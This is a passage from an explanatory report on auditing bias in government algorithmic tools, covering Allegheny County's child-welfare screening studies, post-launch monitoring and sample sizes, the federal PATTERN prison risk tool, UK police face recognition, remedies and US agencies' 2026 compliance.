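With the even tool, the gap between the sexes doubles from 10 people to 20, although fewer honest people of either sex face an investigation. An assessor who tested only the model would have found no disparity in the even tool, and would have reported a gap of 40 people in the uneven tool that claimants did not experience.

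The office should therefore log every override and compare each group's override rate among people with similar scores. If the men's scores are mostly just above the threshold and the women's are far above it, officers may have good reason to cancel more of the men's flags.

### Designs that measure the joint effect

| Design | What the office does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
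| Comparison with the human baseline | Runs the tool on old cases and compares its errors with those of staff | Whether the tool alone would be less accurate or less even than staff | How staff will use it |
| Silent running | Runs the tool on current cases but hides the output from staff | Where the tool and staff disagree about the same people | Whether staff would have changed their minds |
| Before-and-after comparison | Compares decisions and outcomes before and after launch | What changed once staff had the tool | Whether something else caused the change |
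| Staggered or randomised introduction | Picks at random which cases, teams or offices get the tool first | The effect of giving staff the tool | Effects on small groups, and effects that take years |
| Experiment on test cases | Gives staff the same files with different outputs | Whether the output changes their decisions | Whether they behave the same way with live cases |

Amsterdam used the first design to measure its caseworkers' bias. Silent running is a sensible next step because it can't affect anyone's claim, but the office still needs to investigate a sample of cases to learn whether the tool or the officer was right.

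An agency that randomises the tool's introduction can randomise individual cases or whole offices. Randomising cases gives the most precise estimate of the tool's effect for a given number of claims. But an officer who learns from the tool that frequent changes of address are suspicious may start looking for them in cases without a score, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. Randomising whole offices avoids this but requires many offices. A staggered introduction, in which offices start in random order over a year, is easier to accept politically because every office eventually gets the tool.

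An experiment on test cases could show whether softer wording leads to women getting less care, a question the London care-records study left open. The benefits office would give some officers the full file and others only the summary, each in either the man's or the woman's version. Suppose officers with the full file award the man 6.0 hours and the woman 5.8, while officers with the summary award 6.3 and 5.3. The gap is 0.2 hours without the summariser and 1.0 with it, so the summariser adds 0.8 hours and the officers' own bias accounts for the other 0.2.

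### Allegheny County's screening tool

Several research teams have studied one tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate, but state law requires them to investigate allegations of abuse. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but around half of the reports involve a Black child.

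Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given neglect reports a score from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would enter foster care, and showed staff the higher of the two scores. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, staff saw a "mandatory" label instead, although a supervisor could still decide not to investigate.

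A programming fault then created an unplanned experiment. For over a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the tool should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared both scores with what staff did.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.

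This is good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases. That figure isn't a measure of automation bias, because some of those cases may have warranted investigation for reasons the tool did not consider. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that staff were right about the child.

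The researchers suggest that staff did well because they could still open the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. An agency that tests its staff's judgment at launch should test it again once many of them have never worked without the tool.

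### The score alone and the workers' decisions

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions that county staff made between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical rule based on the score alone, under which every child with a score of 15 or more would have been investigated.

The county later told the researchers that their data contained errors, including ID numbers that could each refer to several children, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

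| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The gap under the workers' decisions was less than half of what the score alone would have produced. However, using the score alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, and investigating more people can by itself widen the gap. In the corrected data, a rule that investigated only the mandatory cases would have covered about 27% of the children and still produced a gap of 11.7 points. The finding that staff decisions were more even than the score's therefore still holds.

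That finding is easy to misread. The table also shows that staff had almost the same racial gap with the tool as before it. They narrowed a disparity that the score would have caused if the county had used it alone, which the county never did.

Other results changed more when the data were corrected. The score alone was more accurate than staff in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. An agency and its outside researchers should agree on definitions and exclusions before the study starts.

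Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 staff in 2021 to find out how they had narrowed the gap. Many thought that the tool scored families too high if they had used a lot of public services, and that it ignored the allegation itself. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. Because Black families in the county tend to have longer records with public services, correcting for those records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it.

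Five caseworkers said they considered a family's race, to account for people reporting Black families too readily. That may make decisions fairer, but it could also expose an agency to a claim of disparate treatment. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions, so they suggest an explanation but do not prove it.

### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

The most favourable study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compared 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. Among reports scored 18 to 20, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, which was about two-thirds of its earlier size.

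They also found that the racial gap in removing children from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, roughly half. That estimate uses as its comparison group abuse reports, which the score could not affect. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually use. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose.

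In an earlier evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) studied about 31,000 children before the launch and 34,000 after it. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and tests whether the level or slope differs afterwards. Before the launch, the share of children whom staff investigated had been falling, fastest for Black children. The tool and the policies that came with it largely halted that fall, most noticeably for Black children. Investigations also became more accurate at first, but the improvement faded faster for Black children.

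These two studies can find opposite effects because they rely on different assumptions about what would have happened without the tool. Suppose the share of Black children whom staff investigated fell steadily from 54% to 45% over the 18 months before the launch, then stayed at 45%. The average before the launch was 49.5%, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the tool seems to have lowered the share by 4.5 percentage points. But if the earlier decline would have continued for another 18 months without the tool, the average would have been 40.5%, and the tool would seem to have raised the share by 4.5 points.

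Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent earlier trend in the racial gap. Their better argument is that the gap narrowed most among the reports with the highest scores, for which the tool made investigation the default. A general trend would not obviously produce that pattern. The gap among those reports also stayed narrower in later years, while the overall gap partly widened again.

The studies also used different units and start dates. Stapleton and colleagues counted children, starting in 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, starting in 2010, and classed a report as Black if it involved any Black child. These differences probably help explain why one team found a gap of 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and the other found 10.9. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using data from 2015 to 2017, found no significant change in racial disparities.

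Other changes in the county complicate every before-and-after comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that accompanied the launch. For instance, the county had required a home visit before deciding on any report involving a child under seven, then lowered that age to four.

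The same problem affected a second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), which compared a later version of the tool with the period before any tool. Racial differences generally narrowed, but much else had changed between the two periods, including the arrival of Covid-19. The chance that the county would remove a child within 180 days after an investigation fell by 33.4% for neglect and by 33.3% for abuse, even though the tool played no part in decisions to investigate abuse. Something other than the tool probably caused much of the decline in removals.

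The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, studied the tool's design with outside data analysts. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* reports that the tool could produce gaps in investigation rates between Black and non-Black families. This is compatible with the other results, because the tool's scores can be more uneven than the decisions staff make with them.

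The evidence suggests that the default to investigate narrowed the gap among the highest-scoring reports. Its effect on the overall gap was small or temporary, and may have been zero. Whether a narrower gap is good for children also depends on how it narrowed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated more high-risk cases of both races after the launch, and that the rise was slightly sharper for white children. The added investigations help children if they uncover real danger. Otherwise, they put more children through an unpleasant experience, even if the racial gap is narrower.

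### A randomised trial in another county

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote in 2023 that randomisation was not possible in Allegheny. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere, with a sample of 4,681. A computer randomly chose the families for whom teams of social workers could see a risk score. The teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

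Grimon and Mills judged the results partly by hospital records, which the child-welfare agency does not control. This is a major advantage over studies that measure harm by foster care placements, because the agency's staff influence who enters foster care. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

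Teams with the tool were also less likely to investigate Black children with low scores, and the researchers detected no increase in harm to those children. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or roughly 190, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the tool helped children overall than that it reduced racial disparities.

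The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so their improvement did not come from simply obeying the score. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them time searching through a family's history, and that they paid more attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that letting the algorithm decide alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. They simulated this because a trial without human decisions was neither legal nor practical.

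### Fraud scores and written summaries

The child-welfare results may not apply to fraud work. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or favour familiar patterns of fraud. Pilots and audits should therefore, Ugale argues, examine how people use these tools as well as whether the model is accurate. The argument draws on known habits of judgment, and the article's summary gives no measurements. An office with a fraud score could measure how the score affects officers' decisions by hiding it from them in a random tenth of cases and comparing their decisions with those in the rest.

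Summaries may be riskier than scores. Allegheny's staff could check a doubtful score against the records, and the social workers in the randomised trial could see the allegation and the family's history. The benefits officer who reads only the summary has nothing to check it against, so even an experienced and conscientious one would make the omission error.

The office can measure the harm by sending a random 5% of cases to a second officer, who decides from the full file without seeing the summary or the first award. Officers will disagree on some awards anyway, so the office should compare the average difference for men with that for women. If second officers give women 0.8 hours more than the first officers did, and give men about the same, the summaries are probably reducing the care women get. Reading full files will use up some of the time the summariser saves, but the office can correct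 the award in each case where the second officer finds a need that the summary left out.

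## Repeating the audit after launch

A test result applies to one version of a tool, used by particular staff on a particular set of cases. All of these change after launch, so a result can quickly go out of date. In Amsterdam, for example, Smart Check's bias reversed during its pilot.

### What changes after launch

A tool's error rates may change after launch because the people who apply change. Suppose the benefits office's fraud tool wrongly flags 12% of claimants with steady work records and 27% of those with gaps, whatever their sex. If 20% of the women who claim have gaps, the tool wrongly flags 15% of them overall (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 27%). Then a warehouse that mostly employed women closes, and a year later 40% of the women who claim have gaps. The same tool, with no changes, now wrongly flags 18% of women who claim (0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 27%).

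Policy can also change after launch. If a new rule lets claimants keep more savings, some claims that investigators used to record as wrong become correct, but a tool trained on the old records will keep flagging them. Staff may become busier, or experienced officers may leave and their replacements may trust the scores more. The vendor may replace the model, reword the instructions that come with it or change the threshold for a flag.

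NIST's *Measure*, part of a guide to managing AI risks, mentions several of these changes as reasons to reassess a tool. It calls a change in the incoming cases "data drift" and a change in the model "model drift". It also advises organisations to compare a tool's performance before and after launch, and to decide how often to check it, based on its purpose.

### A schedule with triggers

Laws that require monitoring mostly leave the timetable to the agency. The benefits office could start from this one.

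| When | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Every month | Counts of flags, overrides and complaints for each group |
| Every three months | The automated red-team attacks on the chatbot; a comparison of awards made from summaries with second officers' awards from full files |
| Every year | A full outcome assessment, including random checks on claims the tool did not flag; matched pairs made from recent files; a few days of human red teaming with new attacks |
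| New model version, instructions or threshold | The same attacks and matched pairs on the old and new versions; error counts on old cases; an outcome assessment once there are enough new decisions |
| New use, such as summarising appeals | Every pre-launch test, as if the office were buying a new tool |
| A group's share of claims, or of claimants with work gaps, changes by a fifth | Error counts by group on recent cases; matched pairs made from the new kinds of file |
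| New benefit rules | The chatbot's list of questions with known answers; error counts under the new rules |
| One complaint about a demeaning reply, or three similar complaints in a month | An attempt to reproduce the fault, then attacks or matched pairs aimed at it |
| A third of officers are new | Override rates by group; the experiment that gives officers test cases |

The office needs fixed audit dates because slow changes may never set off a trigger. If the share of women with work gaps rises by one percentage point a year, no single year looks unusual. The office also needs triggers to catch sudden changes. Without them, a vendor's model update in February could affect ten months of decisions before a December audit.

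Automated attacks and matched pairs are easy to rerun, so agencies have little reason to skip them even after a minor update, but an outcome assessment needs investigators' time and months of decisions. Setting the trigger numbers in advance matters more than their exact values, since a manager who decides afterwards whether three complaints are enough will be tempted to wait for more.

### How many people an audit needs

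Would the office notice the rise from 15% to 18% among women? That depends on how many women it counts. It first has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and is usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a change that has really happened, and is usually at least 80%. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

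(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.18 − 0.15)² = 7.84 × 0.275 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two percentages vary by chance. The office divides by the square of the change, so detecting a small change takes a very large sample. Detecting a rise from 15% to 16.5% would take about 9,200 people per group.

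The office therefore needs 2,400 women from before the change and 2,400 from after it. To compare women at 18% with men at 15% in a single year, it would also need 2,400 of each. Showing that the gap between the sexes has grown takes more people, because all four percentages vary by chance. If men stayed at 15% while women rose from 15% to 18%, the office would need about 4,600 people of each sex in each year.

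These figures are for the false positive share. For the false positive rate, the office would need 2,400 people in each group whose claims it knew were correct.

Few pilots are close to this size. Amsterdam's had nearly 1,600 applications. The table shows what a pilot of 1,600 could detect if the true figures were 15% for one group and 18% for the other, first with groups of equal size and then with a minority that makes up 5% of applicants.

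| Size of the groups | Chance of detecting 15% against 18% | Gap it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 and 2,400 | 80% | 3 points |
| 800 and 800 | 37% | about 5 points |
| 80 and 1,520 | 10% | about 14 points |

With 80 minority applicants, the office would probably miss anything short of a near doubling in wrongful flags. Waiting for more data would improve its chances. If it receives 20,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them will come from the minority group. Because the comparison group is so large, about 1,350 minority claims are enough to detect the three-point gap, so the office needs about 16 months of data. It could collect enough claims sooner by pooling results with neighbouring offices that use the same version.

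### What to conclude from too few people

Suppose the pilot wrongly flags 12 of the 80 minority applicants and 228 of the other 1,520, which is 15% of each group. The office can say that it found no difference, but it can't conclude that the tool is fair, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 8 points in the minority applicants' favour to 8 points against them.

If the office has already decided to tolerate a gap of up to three points, it can judge the gap too large when the whole confidence interval lies beyond three points, acceptable when the whole interval lies within three points of zero, and undetermined otherwise. An undetermined result should not count as a pass, since otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to test very few people.

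Matched pairs still work for a small group because the office can make as many altered files as it likes, however few members of the group have applied. Someone can also read all 12 wrongly flagged minority cases and look for a common cause. Neither method replaces the missing outcome data, but a fault found in half of those cases is worth fixing whether or not it is statistically significant.

### Why frequent testing causes false alarms

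Testing every month produces more false alarms than testing once a year, just as checking many care needs at once produces more than checking one. If a tool is fair and the office runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

False alarms are less likely if the office tests the running total of cases each month instead of only the new ones, because the monthly tests then share data. The chance of at least one false alarm in twelve tests is still about 20%, and it rises with each further test. Staff who have investigated two or three false alarms may ignore a real one.

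One remedy is to make each test stricter. Dividing the 5% significance level by twelve gives about 0.4% per test, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. The stricter test needs a larger sample, about 4,200 people per group each month instead of 2,400. An office that receives 10,000 claims a year from women gets only about 830 a month, too few for either test.

A cheaper remedy is to repeat the test on new cases after a monthly alarm and report a disparity only if the second test also finds one. If the tool is fair, the office has about a 3% chance of reporting a disparity at least once in a year. But with only 830 women a month, each test would miss a real three-point gap more than half the time, so the office still needs the annual assessment.

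### A test that allows constant looking

Some statistical tests stay valid however often the office looks and whenever it decides to stop. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapted one such method to fairness audits. It works like a gambler who suspects that a game is rigged. In a simplified version, an auditor suspects that the fraud tool treats women worse, and bets play money on it:

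1. The auditor starts with $1 and pairs each woman with a man who claimed at about the same time.
2. Before learning how the tool treated a pair, the auditor stakes 10% of the money on the woman being the one it wrongly flagged.
3. If the tool wrongly flagged only the woman, the money grows by 10%. If it wrongly flagged only the man, the money shrinks by 10%. If it wrongly flagged both or neither, nothing happens.
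4. If the money ever reaches $20, the auditor stops and reports a disparity.

If the tool is fair, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the auditor can't expect to gain. Suppose 100 auditors each start with $1, bet on a fair tool, and stop if they reach $20. On average, they should finish with $100 between them. If more than five of them reached $20 on average, those winners alone would hold more than $100. So the chance that a fair tool ever produces a false alarm is at most one in 20, even if the auditor checks the money after every claim for years.

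If the tool wrongly flags 18% of women and 15% of men, the money takes about 1,900 pairs on average to reach $20, although an unlucky auditor could need far more. If it wrongly flags 25% of women instead, about 360 pairs are enough. The auditor therefore finds serious bias early, without waiting for a sample size chosen to detect a small gap.

A 10% stake suits a gap of about three points, but an auditor doesn't know the gap in advance. In the full method, the stake starts at zero and a formula adjusts it after each pair, towards whichever group seems to be doing worse. The stake never exceeds half the money. Chugg and colleagues also extended the method to models and populations that change during the audit, and to testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero. They tried it on credit, census and insurance data, so its performance in a working agency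 is still unproven.

An auditor who never reaches $20 has not shown that the tool is fair. The auditor can also lose money during long fair periods, which makes a later fault slower to detect, so it makes sense to start again with $1 at each new version. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An office that expects five versions a year could require $100 instead of $20, which limits that chance to 1% per version and about 5% for the year.

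### The prison risk tool that the law requires officials to retest

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether prisoners will reoffend after release. It adds up points for 15 items, such as age, criminal history and programmes completed, and rates each person as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners in the lower two levels can earn 15 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days, while the others earn 10 and must petition the warden to use their credit. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate the tool every year and publish the results.

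The first review, *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), came from the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. It found that the tool's builders had made mistakes in coding and scoring some items. They rebuilt the tool, and the corrected version, 1.3, came into use in 2022.

The second and third reviews found that version 1.3 predicted reoffending well overall but kept a racial bias from the original version. Among people with the same score, Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely than white people to reoffend, so the tool overstated their risk. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the boundaries between risk levels, which reduced their racial impact but did not change the relationship between scores and reoffending in each group.

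The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It counts people as reoffending if, within three years, they were arrested again (other than for most traffic offences) or returned to federal prison. The table compares each group with white people of the same sex who had the same score.

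| Group | Men: difference in chance of reoffending | Women: difference in chance of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 points lower | 7.9 points lower |
| Hispanic | 4.3 points lower | 4.4 points lower |
| Asian | 9.3 points lower | 9.9 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Native American | 12.5 points higher | 11.1 points higher |

The tool for violent reoffending erred in the opposite direction for Black men. They were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

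Error rates also differed widely. Among men who did not reoffend, the general tool would have rated 41% of Black men, 41% of Native American men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. By this measure, the tool appears equally harsh on Black and Native American men, even though it understates Native American men's risk. The results conflict partly because Native American men reoffended at a much higher rate (72%, against 50% for Black men).

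The results of the four reviews were mixed. The overstatement of Hispanic men's risk shrank from about 6 points to 4.3, but the National Institute of Justice reported that the figure for Black men had continued to worsen and that the figure for Black women had risen from 6.9 points to 7.9. The increase for Black women may well be due to chance, because the fourth review included 1,237 Black women, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points. It is safer to conclude that the bias persisted than that it grew.

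PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, but their error rates differ. The general tool would have rated 29% of the men who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 11% of the women. It would also have missed 64% of the women who did reoffend, compared with 30% of the men. Among people who do not reoffend, women are therefore less likely than men to lose credits because of a wrong rating.

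The research agency calls the racial bias its leading concern and has brought in another statistician. It is also exploring whether the tool could predict new convictions instead of arrests, since arrests partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. In January 2026, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the bias persisted and that officials had not identified an ideal solution. GAO's *Federal Prisons* adds that it was too soon to tell whether conviction data would be usable.

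The GAO also concluded that the department had validated the tool as the law requires, but the latest review was by then 17 months old. More seriously, everyone in that review had left prison before PATTERN was first used in January 2020, and the researchers had calculated the score each person would have received. So six years after the tool began to affect release dates, no published review had tested it on anyone released under it.

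Some delay is unavoidable when an outcome takes three years to observe. But the researchers also examined reoffending after one and two years and found much the same racial differences. Publishing the one-year results first would have given an earlier warning. The benefits office could do the same by first counting the wrong flags that staff correct within a month, then adding successful appeals as they come in.

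### Face recognition at borders and in police searches

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with one or more others and scores how similar the faces are. A match counts only if its score exceeds a threshold, which the agency can change. NIST has tested this software for years and continues to run new versions from developers on large sets of photographs. Its 2019 report on demographic differences covered nearly 200 algorithms and used photographs from sources including US visa applications and border crossings. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though the best did much better.

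Repeated testing shows which products have improved. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the supplier Cognitec cut its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in one it submitted in 2024. An agency doesn't benefit from such improvements if it keeps the old version. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it only in 2025. A border agency can look up its supplier's results, but it still has to test its own cameras, lighting and threshold.

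British police also use a Cognitec algorithm. They run around 25,000 searches a month, comparing images from sources such as security cameras with about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The government commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute.

For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers about ten times each and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. The database included the volunteer in some searches but not in others. If the software returned a match for a volunteer who was not in the database, the laboratory counted a false positive. The results depended heavily on the match threshold.

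| Result | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People in the database whom the software found, threshold 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

The figure for Black people at the lower threshold combines two very different rates, 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 Black women took part, so the 9.9% is imprecise, but the difference is far too large to dismiss. The person at risk is someone in the custody database whom the police may now question, probably a woman who looks similar to the person in the search photograph.

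The test may understate the number of errors. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while police often search with blurred ones. The real database is also about 100 times as large, so each search has many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of them that September and ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the order a month later, Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained that the system was producing fewer leads, and the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

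How much that loss matters depends on how many of the missing matches were correct, which the reported figures do not show. Police could have found out by following up a random sample of searches at both thresholds. Without that information, they could not tell how many fewer crimes they would solve in exchange for protecting people from false matches.

The government published the laboratory's report in December 2025 and described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

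The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. Tests of other police systems suggest that such a claim holds only for the settings tested. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* covers a system for scanning live crowds, tested at three thresholds, and reports no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher ones. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes a 2023 test of London's system in which an imbalance affecting Black people appeared at lower thresholds. Any change of threshold should therefore trigger a new test, as a change of model would.

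The laboratory's own standard counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so almost any system could pass a small enough test. The laboratory chose 401 volunteers partly to avoid this, and the test was large enough to expose the Cognitec algorithm's bias. The Home Office should say how large a difference the test of the replacement could have missed.

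The Home Office has argued throughout that trained staff check every match and look for other evidence before acting. The police inspectorate examined this at its request and reported in November 2026. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on matches. The government had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog a week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

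## Acting on findings, and whether audits change practice

British police chiefs raised the match threshold on their face-search software to protect people from false matches, then reversed the order a month later because forces were losing leads. If an agency waits for a bad result before it sets a limit on acceptable bias, it will set that limit under pressure from the staff who rely on the tool.

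### Agreeing on the response before the test

If the benefits office tolerates a gap of up to three percentage points between men and women, an audit can find the gap acceptable, too large or undetermined. The office can attach an action to each result in advance, and set a separate rule for the chatbot:

- If the gap is acceptable, staff keep using the tool until the next audit.
- If the result is undetermined, staff keep using the tool for its present purpose, but the office can't extend it to new ones and must collect more cases by a fixed date.
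- If the gap is too large, officers stop relying on the tool within ten working days and resume only after a repaired version has passed a fresh test.
- If the chatbot demeans someone who asked an ordinary question, staff take it offline the same day.

How much bias an agency should tolerate in a tool depends on the harm it could cause. A fraud tool that stops people's payments needs a stricter limit than one that delays them by a day.

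One named person, such as the head of the benefits service, should have the duty to act on the audit's findings. The manager who bought the tool is a poor choice for this role. A more senior official could overrule the person responsible, but only in writing, with reasons and an end date that the office publishes.

Audits measure averages, so individuals also need a way to appeal. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to verify that people can get the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a responsible human and obtain a timely remedy. The woman whose summary left out her difficulty washing can't object to a document she has never seen, so the office should send her the summary with the decision. It should also count successful appeals by group, though a low count proves little because many people never appeal.

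### Choosing a remedy and checking it

| Remedy | Evidence that justifies it | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace the model | The tool misjudges one group at any threshold, because of its data, its target or its instructions | Test it on new cases that nobody used for the repair, and recount errors for every group |
| Change the threshold | The scores are informative for every group, but the tool flags too many people | Compare wrong flags and missed errors at both thresholds, by group |
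| Restrict the use | The disparity comes from one kind of case | Check the logs to see that staff have stopped using the tool there, and assess outcomes in those cases |
| Compensate people | Records show who received a decision that relied on faulty output | Count how many of those people the office has found, reassessed and repaid |
| Withdraw the tool | Repairs have failed, staff do at least as well without it, or the agency can't justify its purpose | Run the same outcome assessment on the process that replaces it |

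Amsterdam's retrained model passed the bias test on old data but failed it on new applicants, so any retrained tool needs another small pilot. The benefits office can't retrain its vendor's summariser, but it can rewrite its instructions, for example by requiring every summary to list each recorded need for help. It should then test the summariser on fresh files, because whoever rewrote the instructions was probably looking at the failures in the first 300.

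Changing a threshold is quicker, and the office can estimate the effect first. Suppose its fraud tool scores 10,000 claims, half of them from women.

| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1,000 | 500 |
| Women wrongly flagged | 420 (8.4%) | 120 (2.4%) |
| Men wrongly flagged | 180 (3.6%) | 80 (1.6%) |
| Flagged claims that contain an error | 400 | 300 |

Raising the threshold would cut the gap from 4.8 points to 0.8, but the office would miss 100 more errors. Those errors are among the 500 claims between the two thresholds, so at the current threshold officers investigate four correct claims for every extra error they find. The higher threshold seems worth it unless the errors are very large. Women would still be 1.5 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged, so the office should keep looking for the cause.

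If the office restricts a tool, it should remove access to it for the affected work, because busy officers might ignore a memo telling them not to use it to summarise home-care files.

Compensation is harder because an audit usually establishes a difference between groups without identifying who was harmed. If second officers find that women received 0.8 hours too little on average, some of those women received the right amount and others were several hours short. The office therefore has to reopen every award an officer made from a summary, starting with the files that record a need the summary left out. Waiting for people to ask would mostly help those who had heard about the fault and had the energy to complain. A woman who received four hours a week instead of seven for a year has missed 156 hours of care. The office can't return those hours, but it can correct her award and repay what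 she or her family spent on help, provided it has kept the logs.

### Whether federal agencies met the 2026 deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and their article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes 15 by name.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
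|---|---|
| Said that they had complied | Labor, with one high-impact use; Veterans Affairs, with 90 in operation; NASA, with one |
| Had met some requirements | State; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory; the EPA, for a records system |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation; Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Small Business Administration |
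| Did not sort uses by risk | General Services Administration |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Transportation; Commerce; Health and Human Services; Justice; Homeland Security |

Even the first row needs qualification. NASA's own inventory showed that the agency had not finished its monitoring plans or an independent review. Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for its 90 uses, but four others became exempt because it retired them or moved them back to an earlier stage. The survey can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the agencies reported on themselves and many do not appear in the article.

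Several agencies that missed the deadline do work where bias would matter most. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, listed nine high-impact uses, including face recognition, and had not completed its impact assessments when it published its 2025 inventory, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

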